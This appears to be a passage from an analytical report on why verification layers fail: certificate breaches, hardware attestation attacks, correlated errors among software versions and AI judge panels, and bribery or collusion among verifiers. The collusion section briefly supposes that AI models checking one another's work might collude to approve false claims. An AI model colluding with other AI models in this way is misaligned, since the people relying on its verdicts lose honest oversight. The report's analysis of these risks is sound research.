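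Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified at least 531 false certificates and found that browsers at 298,140 internet addresses had sent DigiNotar queries about the false Google certificate. Of these addresses, 95% were in Iran. The address count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some older browsers never sent such queries. ENISA mentions that a security expert argued in the press that activists had died because DigiNotar didn't report the breach promptly, but ENISA offers no evidence for this.

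The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were stored on servers the intruder controlled, so nobody could produce a complete list of the certificates DigiNotar had signed. Browser makers had to stop trusting the company, which also invalidated its customers' genuine certificates, including those of Dutch government services. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. An independent auditor had examined the company every year, yet the investigators found weak administrator passwords and no antivirus protection.

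### Public logs of certificates

Two Google engineers, Ben Laurie and Adam Langley, were soon working on a way to make false certificates visible. Langley's blog post *Certificate Transparency* (ImperialViolet, 2011) outlines the plan. Authorities' certificates go into a public log, websites show browsers proof that their certificate is in it, and the owners of web addresses watch the log for certificates they didn't order. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* describes the logs as append-only, meaning that new entries can be added but old ones can't be quietly removed. This would prevent the kind of tampering that happened at DigiNotar, where the intruder altered the company's own log.

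Chrome now requires this proof, according to transparency.dev. Anyone who gains use of an authority's key must therefore publish each false certificate, or Chrome will reject it. This removes the secrecy that let one certificate work for weeks, but it doesn't stop the authority from signing something false, and the log still accepts false certificates.

The benefit depends on whether anybody checks the log. Google would probably have spotted an unexpected google.com certificate quickly, but a small charity may never check. A log also gives less protection when an attack takes only minutes. The forged release of rsETH was visible on a public blockchain as soon as it happened, but by then the thieves had the tokens. The visibility did help KelpDAO stop later attempts.

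### When revocation fails

After discovering a false certificate, an authority can revoke it, which means announcing that nobody should trust it any longer. At first, DigiNotar could revoke only the certificates it knew about, because its server for answering browsers' queries did not treat unfamiliar certificates as revoked. On 1 September, on the investigators' advice, DigiNotar changed the server to report every certificate missing from the company's records as revoked. This revoked false certificates that nobody had found yet, but it could have missed some, because the intruder may have been able to give a false certificate the same serial number as a genuine one.

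The announcement must also reach the relying party. An attacker who controls a victim's connection can block the browser's query or fake the reply. ENISA found that browsers often sent no query, or gave no clear warning when the query failed. It recommended that browsers treat the certificate as invalid when no answer arrives. An attacker could then no longer succeed by blocking the query, but an outage at the authority would make every website that uses it look unsafe. Users may also ignore warnings. When a New Zealand bank accidentally let its certificate expire, all but one of 300 users clicked past the warning.

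Some authorities may be too important to revoke. In March 2011 a similar attack hit Comodo, which held roughly a quarter of the market, and ENISA warned that withdrawing trust from a company that size would have had serious consequences worldwide. DigiNotar was much easier to give up, yet most of its remaining public certificates stayed valid until 1 November, and the Dutch tax administration kept using some after that with extra security measures. Relying parties that can't do without a verifier will hesitate to cut it off, which may give an attacker extra weeks.

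For a bridge, revocation usually comes too late to recover anything. LayerZero could replace its nodes and change its keys, but cancelling the attestation would not have brought the rsETH back.

### Keys that expire quickly

A false certificate that expires after a few days becomes harmless even if nobody discovers it or no browser checks whether it has been revoked. The last traces of the intruder in DigiNotar's network date from 24 July, and the large-scale interception took place in August. If browsers had rejected every certificate valid for more than a week, the false Google certificate would probably have expired before most of the harm occurred. The intruder might have avoided this by issuing certificates with later start dates, though a public log would have revealed them before they became valid.

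Short lifetimes limit the use of stolen logins, as they do with LiteLLM's temporary publishing passwords. LayerZero's attackers started using the developer's session keys more than three weeks after they had infected the laptop. Keys that lasted a day would have expired by then, but the malware also gave the attackers remote access to the laptop, so they could probably have collected new ones. Expiry works best against attackers who have lost access, because those who still have it can often steal new keys as well. LayerZero has therefore combined shorter sessions with a device check on every administrative request, and a developer's login no longer gives administrator powers.

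Frequent renewal makes customers more dependent on the issuer. When certificates last a year, an authority can be offline for a weekend without much trouble, but when they last only a day, the same outage makes its customers' websites fail.

### Keys inside chips

Some attestations come from a processor instead of an organisation. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The chip encrypts the protected program's memory. When the program starts, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the program's code and signs a report containing it. The signing key traces back to the manufacturer, much as a certificate traces back to an authority. A remote customer can check the signature, compare the fingerprint with the expected one and decide whether to send any data.

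Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works for AI. The customer checks a report from the main processor and another from the Nvidia chip that runs the model. The system encrypts prompts, answers and the model itself as they pass between the chips, so that the computer's owner can't read them. Developers also want to use such reports as evidence about the model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) lists earlier work that uses them to certify a model's performance, fairness or safety scores, because mathematical proofs of the same facts would take far too much computation.

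In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack that extracts signing keys from Intel and AMD processors. They placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that some of the keys came from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. The attack exploits a shortcut in the encryption. Identical data produces identical encrypted data, which leaves patterns an observer can study (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

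An attacker with an extracted key can sign reports about programs that aren't running in a protected environment. The researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's system, because they could run AI programs without the protection and still pass the checks. A customer relying on those checks would send confidential prompts to a computer whose owner could read them.

SecurityWeek notes that the attack requires physical access, so a remote criminal would need help from someone who can reach the machine. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a trade-off consistent with that decision, in which designers gave up resistance to physical attacks to protect very large memories with little loss of speed. Customers must therefore trust the cloud company to guard its machines. Many will find that acceptable, since large cloud companies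 have good physical security and a reputation to lose. But some customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud company, and for them the attack removes much of the benefit.

Guarding one data centre doesn't stop an attacker from buying the same type of processor, extracting its key at home and using it to make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. The customer therefore needs to know where the machine is and who looks after it, as well as what kind of chip signed the report. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the chip's report. That would help against keys extracted elsewhere, but the endorsement is another attestation, and the organisation that issues it can be careless or suffer a breach.

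Revoking an extracted key is possible in principle, but only if someone knows it has leaked, and a customer has no reason to suspect a leak when the machine has trusted status. Even a key that has not leaked certifies only which program the chip loaded, and that program may still use false data, as LayerZero's verifier did.

### Chips that check AI agreements

Governments could use signed chip reports to check compliance with an AI agreement. For example, if two countries agreed to limit the size of training runs, each AI chip could sign a record of the computing it had done, and foreign inspectors could read the records without seeing the models or the data.

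The country under inspection owns the chips, so it would have unlimited physical access to them. It would also have far more money than the university researchers who broke existing products for under $1,000. If it extracted the signing keys, it could sign false records of small, permitted training runs while carrying out a large one. A rival that had cut back on other intelligence-gathering because the records looked clean might then be worse off than with no chip records at all. Attackers could also exploit a fault in the checking equipment to learn what a chip was computing, and if the design included a remote off switch, whoever stole the controlling key could shut down a competitor's data centres.

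Supporters reasonably reply that today's products are weak against physical attacks largely because their makers preferred speed, and that a chip designed for inspections could trade memory speed for stronger encryption. The chip could sit in a sealed case that shows if it has been opened. Inspectors could arrive without notice, count the chips, examine a sample of the seals and compare the signed records with the site's electricity use. A cheat would have to get past all of these checks for enough chips to train a large model.

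This would make cheating considerably harder, but most of the additional assurance comes from the inspections. The signed records would mainly save inspectors time by showing them what each site's operators admit to. Inspectors would also have to match every key to a chip they had physically counted. Otherwise, a country could extract one key and use it to sign records for thousands of machines that nobody had seen.

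## Several verifiers that make the same mistakes

After the KelpDAO theft, LayerZero began raising its defaults to at least three verifiers. Relying parties add verifiers hoping that an attacker who can deceive one can't deceive the others, and that one will catch what another misses. Both hopes depend on the verifiers failing for different reasons.

### What independence buys

A threshold rule, or k-of-n rule, accepts a claim once at least k of n verifiers approve it. Suppose each verifier has a probability c of being compromised, and that compromised verifiers approve a false claim while the others reject it. Suppose also that the compromise of one verifier makes the compromise of another no more likely. The chance that exactly i of them are compromised is

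C(n, i) · cⁱ · (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i verifiers from n. A false claim passes when i is at least k, so its total chance of passing, P, is the sum of these terms from i = k to i = n.

With five verifiers, c = 0.05 and three approvals needed, the probability that exactly three verifiers approve a false claim is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.00113. The probability that four or five approve it adds only 0.00003. A false claim therefore passes about 0.12% of the time, compared with 5% for a single verifier.

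The five verifiers may also share a common cause of failure, an event that defeats them all at once, such as a bug in a program they all run or a false data source they all read. If this event has probability q, a false claim passes with probability q + (1 − q)P, which is about 2.1% when q is 2%. Adding verifiers hardly reduces this. Requiring four approvals out of seven cuts P to 0.02%, but the total only falls to 2.0%. Halving q with the original five verifiers would lower the total to 1.1%.

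Requiring all five verifiers to approve doesn't remove the common cause either, and it makes the layer easier to block. If each verifier has a 5% chance of being unavailable or hostile, there is about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one is, and that one can block everything. Under the three-of-five rule, at least three would have to be unavailable or hostile, and the chance of that is only 0.12%.

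These figures also assume that the verifiers don't coordinate, and that nobody designs a claim to fool several of them. The false Collatz proof got past two Lean checkers by exploiting a different bug in each.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers tried the same idea long before anyone used AI judges. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. Reliability estimates for these systems were based on the assumption that the programs would fail independently.

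Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers had already revised the specification after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities in it. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

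Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 inputs, given their individual failure rates. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

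Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line with a given point as the vertex. Each common fault that the researchers examined appeared in programs by students from both universities.

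Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming process casual. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs, where they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had counted matching faults rather than joint failures and had not tested whether the programs failed independently. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same difficult input. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

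Voting still reduced failures, and Knight and Leveson never said their result made it useless. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, about 17 times lower. But given the individual rates, groups of three independent programs would have had a failure rate of about 0.000001, so a designer who assumed independence would have understated the actual rate by a factor of more than thirty.

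Testing can't rule out an error shared by several verifiers when the required reliability is extreme. US aviation rules in effect allow a critical system one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent at such levels, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

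Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs took the same geometrical shortcut, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

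Taking the majority output of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original failures came from one bad program, which two correct programs could outvote. Voting could not remove a mistake that two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

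Kohli gave each judge a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges. A correlation of 1 means two judges are wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 means knowing one judge's errors doesn't help predict the other's. The average correlation across pairs was 0.39.

To turn this into a number of votes, start with the fact that averaging n independent votes divides their variance by n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The panel's average is therefore only as steady as that of

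n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. For nine judges with r at 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or 2.18 effective votes. As the panel grows, the result approaches a ceiling of 1/r.

| Correlation r | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation, judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes reached about 94%. Even when all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their votes were independent.

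Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about. But this ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. The panel had only 2.7 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 when choosing the better of two chatbot responses, a different task with definite right answers.

Ignoring the overlap can also mislead people who use judges to compare AI systems. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built a panel of ten judges from five models with two prompts each, and found that it provided about as much information as 3.5 independent votes. On samples of 100 items from one category, treating the 1,000 votes as separate observations produced a statistically significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% when counting each item only once.

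### Whether better models err more alike

Most of the evidence suggests models' errors become more similar as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

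More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 with five small open-weight models. The three stronger models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. The five small models were equivalent to 2.8 independent votes because their errors had a correlation of 0.20, although they were right only 66% of the time.

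The stronger judges are still much better verifiers. These figures imply that two of them are both wrong on about 5% of items, compared with about 16% for two of the weaker ones. The stronger judges make far fewer errors, but a larger fraction of those errors are shared. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of expert services, models this pattern by assuming that progress removes individual errors faster than shared ones. If the pattern continues, relying parties will gain from better judges but benefit less from consulting several.

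The overlap varies greatly between tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers on its 62 questions. A relying party therefore needs to measure the correlation on the kind of claim it checks.

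### Judges that resemble the claimant

A judge can share mistakes with other judges and also with the model it is judging. If the judge and the model have learned the same falsehood, the judge will accept a wrong answer based on it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers as wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

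Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% against 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

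*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link among 18 models from six families. A developer who uses one model to check a closely related one should therefore expect a higher false-accept rate than tests on unrelated models suggest.

### Different owners, data and methods

Choosing judges from different companies reduces shared mistakes only a little. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between judges was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Using different companies still helps protect against compromise, since an attacker who takes over one company's servers does not automatically control another's.

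Mixing strong and weak judges increases independence but does not always improve verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six stronger ones, the number of effective votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The trio of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% with only 1.4 effective votes. On a harder set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel was the most accurate. Weak judges can also lower a panel's accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

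Verifiers that work in different ways are more promising. A program that compares names and numbers exactly won't be persuaded by a fluent wrong answer, as a language model might be. People also seem to differ more than models do. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tasks. Verifiers also need different data sources, as the KelpDAO theft showed.

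Knight and Leveson recommended learning from hardware engineers, who look for ways several components could fail together and redesign those components, instead of relying on chance to make them different.

Another option is to treat disagreement as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps. If the programs' outputs differed too much, the system disconnected and the crew followed backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, disagreement turned the signals red. Nearly 90% of the errors in Kohli's panel were on items where the judges disagreed, so having a person review those items could catch most of the errors. But that person would have to review 68% of all the items.

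### Weighting votes by correlation

A relying party can also keep the same judges and give less weight to those that duplicate others. Kohli found that this helped little. Weights based on correlation closed about 21% of the gap between the panel and independent voting on one dataset, but did worse than a simple majority on another. Weighting judges by accuracy raised the score on the main task only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

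Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan had much more success with six judges in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026). Their method estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, and lets this differ between true and false claims. It learns from the votes alone, without correct answers. When the judges had to decide whether a passage answered a question, the method was right 90% of the time, against 80% for a simple majority and 82% for a weighted one. It also beat the simple majority by ten percentage points at recognising toxic comments and by eight at spotting faulty summaries.

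The formula measures how much the average vote varies and ignores any information in the pattern of votes, so Kohli goes too far in arguing that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from about 2.2. In an extreme example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, each judge approves half of all true claims and half of all false ones, so a single vote gives no information about whether a claim is true. But the judges mostly vote the same way on each true claim and split evenly on each false one. A large panel can therefore identify true claims by how much the judges agree, even when most of them reject the claim.

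Real judges are unlikely to behave so neatly, and the two studies used different tasks and panels, so it is hard to say how widely the gains would apply. Balasubramanian and colleagues also compared their method with majority voting, while Kohli found that the best single judge beat every voting method on three of four datasets. Kuai and colleagues report a smaller gain over majority voting, 3.5 percentage points, from a scheme that also gives less weight to judges resembling the claimant.

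A relying party can choose between these options by testing them on claims with known answers. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that picks a voting rule using 100 labelled examples. It picked a simple majority on all eight outside datasets of factual claims.

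## Collusion and bribery among verifiers

Verifiers may approve the same false claim because they share a blind spot, but they may also do so deliberately. A claimant may bribe a verifier to hide what the verifier found. Verifiers may also collude, for example by agreeing to approve one another's work or to vote for the same false answer. Adding an honest verifier may expose a colleague who took a bribe, but does little when the majority is colluding. AI models that check one another's work might also come to collude in approving false claims.

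### Paying a verifier to stay silent

The economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of bribery between a claimant and a verifier in 1986. A principal (the relying party), such as a factory owner, employs an agent (the claimant) to do a job and a supervisor (the verifier) to watch the agent. The agent knows whether the job is easy or hard, but the owner doesn't. When it is easy, the agent can pretend it is hard, do less work and collect the same pay. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy, and can hide this proof but can't fabricate it.

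Let D be what concealment is worth to the agent, who will pay any bribe up to that amount. The supervisor receives less value than the agent spends. *Bargaining and collusion in a regulatory relationship* (Fiocco and Gilli) gives two reasons for this loss: both sides risk prosecution, and favours such as entertainment or a future job are often worth less to the recipient than they cost the giver. If each dollar of value the supervisor receives costs the agent 1 + μ dollars, the supervisor receives a fraction k = 1/(1 + μ) of what the agent spends. The largest bribe the agent will pay is therefore worth kD to the supervisor, so to deter bribery the owner must pay at least kD more for proof than for a report that nothing turned up. If D is $100,000 and each dollar received costs the agent $1.25, k is 0.8 and the extra payment must be at least $80,000.

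The owner pays this reward only when the supervisor produces proof. If that happens in one inspection out of ten, the reward costs an average of $8,000 per inspection, which the owner could recover by cutting the supervisor's basic pay by the same amount. A supervisor who didn't mind risk would accept the cut, so preventing bribery would cost the owner nothing. Most people do mind risk, and want extra pay if they are to trade some of their basic pay for an occasional large reward. For small risks, this extra pay rises with the square of the reward, so doubling D makes it about four times as large.

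### When stakes rise and pay does not

Many verifiers earn the same amount regardless of what a claim is worth. If concealment is worth D to the claimant and each dollar spent on a bribe is worth k dollars to the verifier, a bribe can succeed once kD exceeds R, the fixed reward for honest reporting. With R at $10,000 and k at 0.8, the verifier has no financial reason to accept a bribe when concealment is worth less than $12,500. If concealment is worth $1 million, the claimant can offer a bribe worth up to $800,000 to the verifier.

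Tests on ordinary claims won't reveal this weakness, because nobody offers bribes on them. The chance of compromise, c in the formula for when a verification layer does harm, rises with the value of the claim, so the false claims most likely to get through are also the most damaging. With penalties, a verifier who would be caught with probability g and then lose F will require a bribe worth more than R + gF. But that sum is also fixed, so a valuable enough claim can still justify a larger bribe unless the relying party raises the sum as the stakes grow or limits how much can depend on one verdict.

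The relying party can also reduce D, as Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed when they applied the model to utilities, where a regulator reports a company's costs to the government. If the company keeps every dollar it saves, it has a strong reason to cut costs and an equally strong reason to pay the regulator to overstate them. If the government instead reimburses part of the actual costs, both reasons weaken. It may therefore be reasonable for the government to accept some waste in order to reduce bribery.

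Fiocco and Gilli show that a government may do best to tolerate some collusion. In their model, a regulator who falsely reports high costs lets the company charge more, but the higher price reduces sales, which shrinks the gains the two bargain over. When customers buy almost the same amount at any price, as with energy or sanitation, the company loses few sales. It will therefore pay larger bribes, and outbidding those bribes can cost the public more than the collusion does. This theoretical result counts only the money at stake, so it wouldn't justify tolerating bribes for safety certificates.

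When verifiers receive large rewards for incriminating evidence and can invent that evidence, a corrupt inspector can threaten to report an honest claimant unless the claimant pays. Tirole's model assumes that verifiers cannot invent evidence. This is reasonable for a document that the owner can authenticate, but not for an inspector's unsupported opinion.

Dividing the work among several verifiers can make bribery easier to prevent. *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior* (1999) analyses regulators who each make their own corrupt offers to a company, and finds that competition between them loosens the constraints on a government trying to prevent collusion. A regulator who knows only part of the company's business can also offer the company less in return for a bribe. The benefit disappears if the regulators cooperate.

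### A bribe that costs nothing

Some blockchain systems establish facts such as election results or share prices by vote, because a program on a blockchain can't look them up directly. Each voter who matches the majority earns a reward, P, and the others earn nothing. A voter who expects the others to vote honestly therefore earns the most by voting honestly too.

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a method, credited to Andrew Miller, for overturning such a vote. A briber promises to pay P plus a little more, ε, to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the false answer loses. Suppose there are 101 voters, P is $10 and ε is $1. The table shows what a single voter receives.

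| Vote | If the true answer wins | If the false answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| True | $10 | $0 |
| False, with no bribe on offer | $0 | $10 |
| False, with the bribe on offer | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe on offer, voting false pays more whichever answer wins, which makes it a dominant strategy. If all the voters follow it, the false answer wins, the voting system pays them their usual $10, and the briber owes nothing. Even if the attack fails, at most 50 people will have voted false, so the briber can't lose more than $550.

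The attack depends on several assumptions. The voters must believe that the briber will pay. A blockchain contract can guarantee payment by holding the money and releasing it automatically. The briber must be able to see how each person voted. The voters must care more about the payments than about the truth or any damage a false verdict does to the system. Each voter must also think their own vote is unlikely to decide the result.

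That last assumption answers a doubt that a reader called Woett raised in the discussion under DanielVarga's *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (2015). Woett argued that if false voting were dominant, the game should have only one equilibrium, meaning one outcome from which no voter would gain by switching. The game does have others, such as when 51 people vote true and 50 vote false, because a true voter who switches changes the result and still gets $10. But the voters would have to arrange this exact split, and everyone would rather be among the 50 who receive $11.

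### Replies to the attack

Buterin considers a looser version of that arrangement, in which all the voters agree to vote true with a probability of, say, 60%. The true answer would probably win, and the group would collect part of the bribe. But anyone who gains by voting false 40% of the time gains even more by always voting false, so voters would break the agreement.

Another defense is to let a later vote decide who earned the reward in an earlier one. The briber would then have to corrupt every future vote as well. Buterin objects that a briber who buys one distant vote outright gives people a reason to cooperate in all the votes before it. He adds that people care less about distant payments, so the amount the briber must be able to pay is very large but not infinite.

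Buterin prefers a simpler method from Paul Sztorc, in which voters put down large deposits and the losing side forfeits more the closer the vote is. If voters could lose $1,000 each in a near tie, the briber would have to promise each of them more than $1,010 and convince them that he could pay up to $50,500 in total. This stops attackers who don't have that much money, but one who does still pays nothing if the attack works.

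Voters may also be more honest than the theory assumes. Buterin points out that Bitcoin has the same weakness. At the time, miners, the computers that extend Bitcoin's record, earned 25 bitcoins for each block on the winning branch, and a briber could have promised them 25.01 for each block on a losing branch. Bitcoin had survived anyway, perhaps because enough miners were altruistic to make a bribery attack's success uncertain. In a follow-up, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), Buterin warns that this kind of security holds only against colluders up to a certain size; attackers large enough to be sure of winning pay nothing.

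All these replies let the voters decide what counts as true. An outside check on a small share of votes would change their incentives. Suppose a reliable auditor re-examines 2% of verdicts, pays the true voters their $10 and takes $1,000 from each false voter. If everyone else votes false, a true voter can expect 0.02 × $10, or $0.20, while a false voter can expect 0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000, a loss of $10.20. The briber would then have to actually pay voters to make up the difference. Designers often chose voting because they didn't want to trust an auditor, but for anyone willing to trust one occasionally, audits are a much stronger defence than larger rewards.

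### The price of a small vote

Adding independent verifiers makes it less likely that most of them are compromised by chance, but it can also make a majority cheaper to bribe. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows that an attacker can arrange bribes so that each small participant's choice barely affects whether the attack succeeds. Most of the damage from an attack also falls on people other than the participant deciding whether to take the bribe.

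If 10,000 voters each own $100 of a system's tokens, a false verdict that halves the tokens' value would cost them $500,000 in total. But a voter who believes that one vote changes the chance of that verdict by one in a thousand expects to lose only five cents by selling the vote. At that price, a briber could buy a majority for about $250. Giving the voters more tokens would help only slightly, because each would still count only a thousandth of their potential loss.

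Bribing verifiers on the largest blockchain networks is technically possible but may be expensive. Ethereum's validators lock up ether as a deposit and vote on which transactions are valid. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working contracts that pay validators to vote for a competing version of the blockchain, to stop validating, or to bias the network's random numbers. The best bribe for getting a validator to leave, which would increase the attacker's share of the remaining votes, was 9.23 ether, or about $34,000. The paper calls this practical, but Ethereum had about a million validators in 2025, so removing just 1% of them at that price would cost over $340 million.

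### Disputed votes on Polymarket

Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, has often had to settle ambiguous questions by vote, using a system called UMA. Anyone can propose the result of a bet by putting up a $750 bond, and anyone can challenge the proposal. If the dispute continues, owners of UMA's tokens vote on it, and those with more tokens have more votes.

By March 2025, people had bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reports that the market's odds of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had announced no agreement. The bet then paid out as "yes". Many users accused a large token holder of manipulating the result. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack* separately identifies a voter called BornTooLate.eth, who had about 1.3 million tokens and was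 among the five largest voters.

UMA's supporters denied that this was an attack. *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a user called Tenadome, who blamed negligence. Tenadome said the large voters were the same people who voted in every dispute, and that they were mostly connected with UMA's team and did not bet on Polymarket. According to Tenadome, they ignored a clarification of the rules because they wanted their rewards and feared the penalty for voting with the minority.

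CoinDesk also found that nobody seemed to have made a large profit, which counts against a paid plot, though bettors can spread their winnings over many accounts. If Tenadome is right, nobody needed to bribe the voters. People who earn money for matching the majority have a reason to vote for the answer they expect to win, even when they think it is wrong. A few large voters can create that expectation, and the false answer then wins for the same reason as in the P plus epsilon attack.

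According to CoinDesk (2025), Polymarket said the bet had settled too soon, but it stood by the voting process and refused refunds because this was not a "market failure". It promised clearer rules.

Clearer rules would also help with some disputes that involve no collusion. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a bet on whether Polymarket would launch its American service before the end of the year. In November the company opened the service to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as a launch. The question went to a vote in December. A corrupt vote is much harder to prove when honest people can disagree about the right answer.

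### Reviewer rings in computer science

Researchers who submit papers to a computer science conference often review other submissions to it, which makes them both claimants and verifiers. In 2021 Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, warned in *Communications of the ACM* that some of them had formed collusion rings. The members told one another the titles of their papers, although reviewers weren't supposed to know who had written what. Many conferences let reviewers say which papers they would like to review, so the members hid their connections and asked for each other's. They then wrote very favourable reviews and pressured other reviewers to agree.

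Tirole's inequality suggests why such rings form easily. An accepted paper can help someone get a job or a promotion, so D is large. The bribe is a good review in return, which takes almost no effort to give, leaves no payment to trace and is very valuable to the recipient. Reviewers usually earn nothing for an honest report, so R is close to zero.

Littman did not name the people or the conferences, which protected those involved but kept readers from checking the details. The number of rings is also unknown. A friend's favourable review looks much like an honest one, and people who work on the same narrow subject have good reasons to ask to review each other's papers.

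This makes rings hard to detect from reviewers' requests alone. Jecmen and colleagues added simulated rings to two realistic conference datasets and tested whether fraud-detection programs could find them from the requests. In one dataset, colluders who escaped detection were still assigned up to 30% of the papers by other members. When ten colluders asked to review all of one another's papers, the groups that the programs flagged overlapped with the real ring by at most 31%.

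### Secret random assignment

Organisers can instead make it harder for colluders to be assigned each other's papers. If 20 of a conference's 2,000 reviewers belong to a ring and every paper gets three reviewers at random, the chance that a member's paper goes to at least one other member is only about 3%. But a random reviewer may know nothing about the subject. If the three are drawn only from people qualified to review the paper, and 20 of those 40 people are in the ring, the chance rises to nearly 90%.

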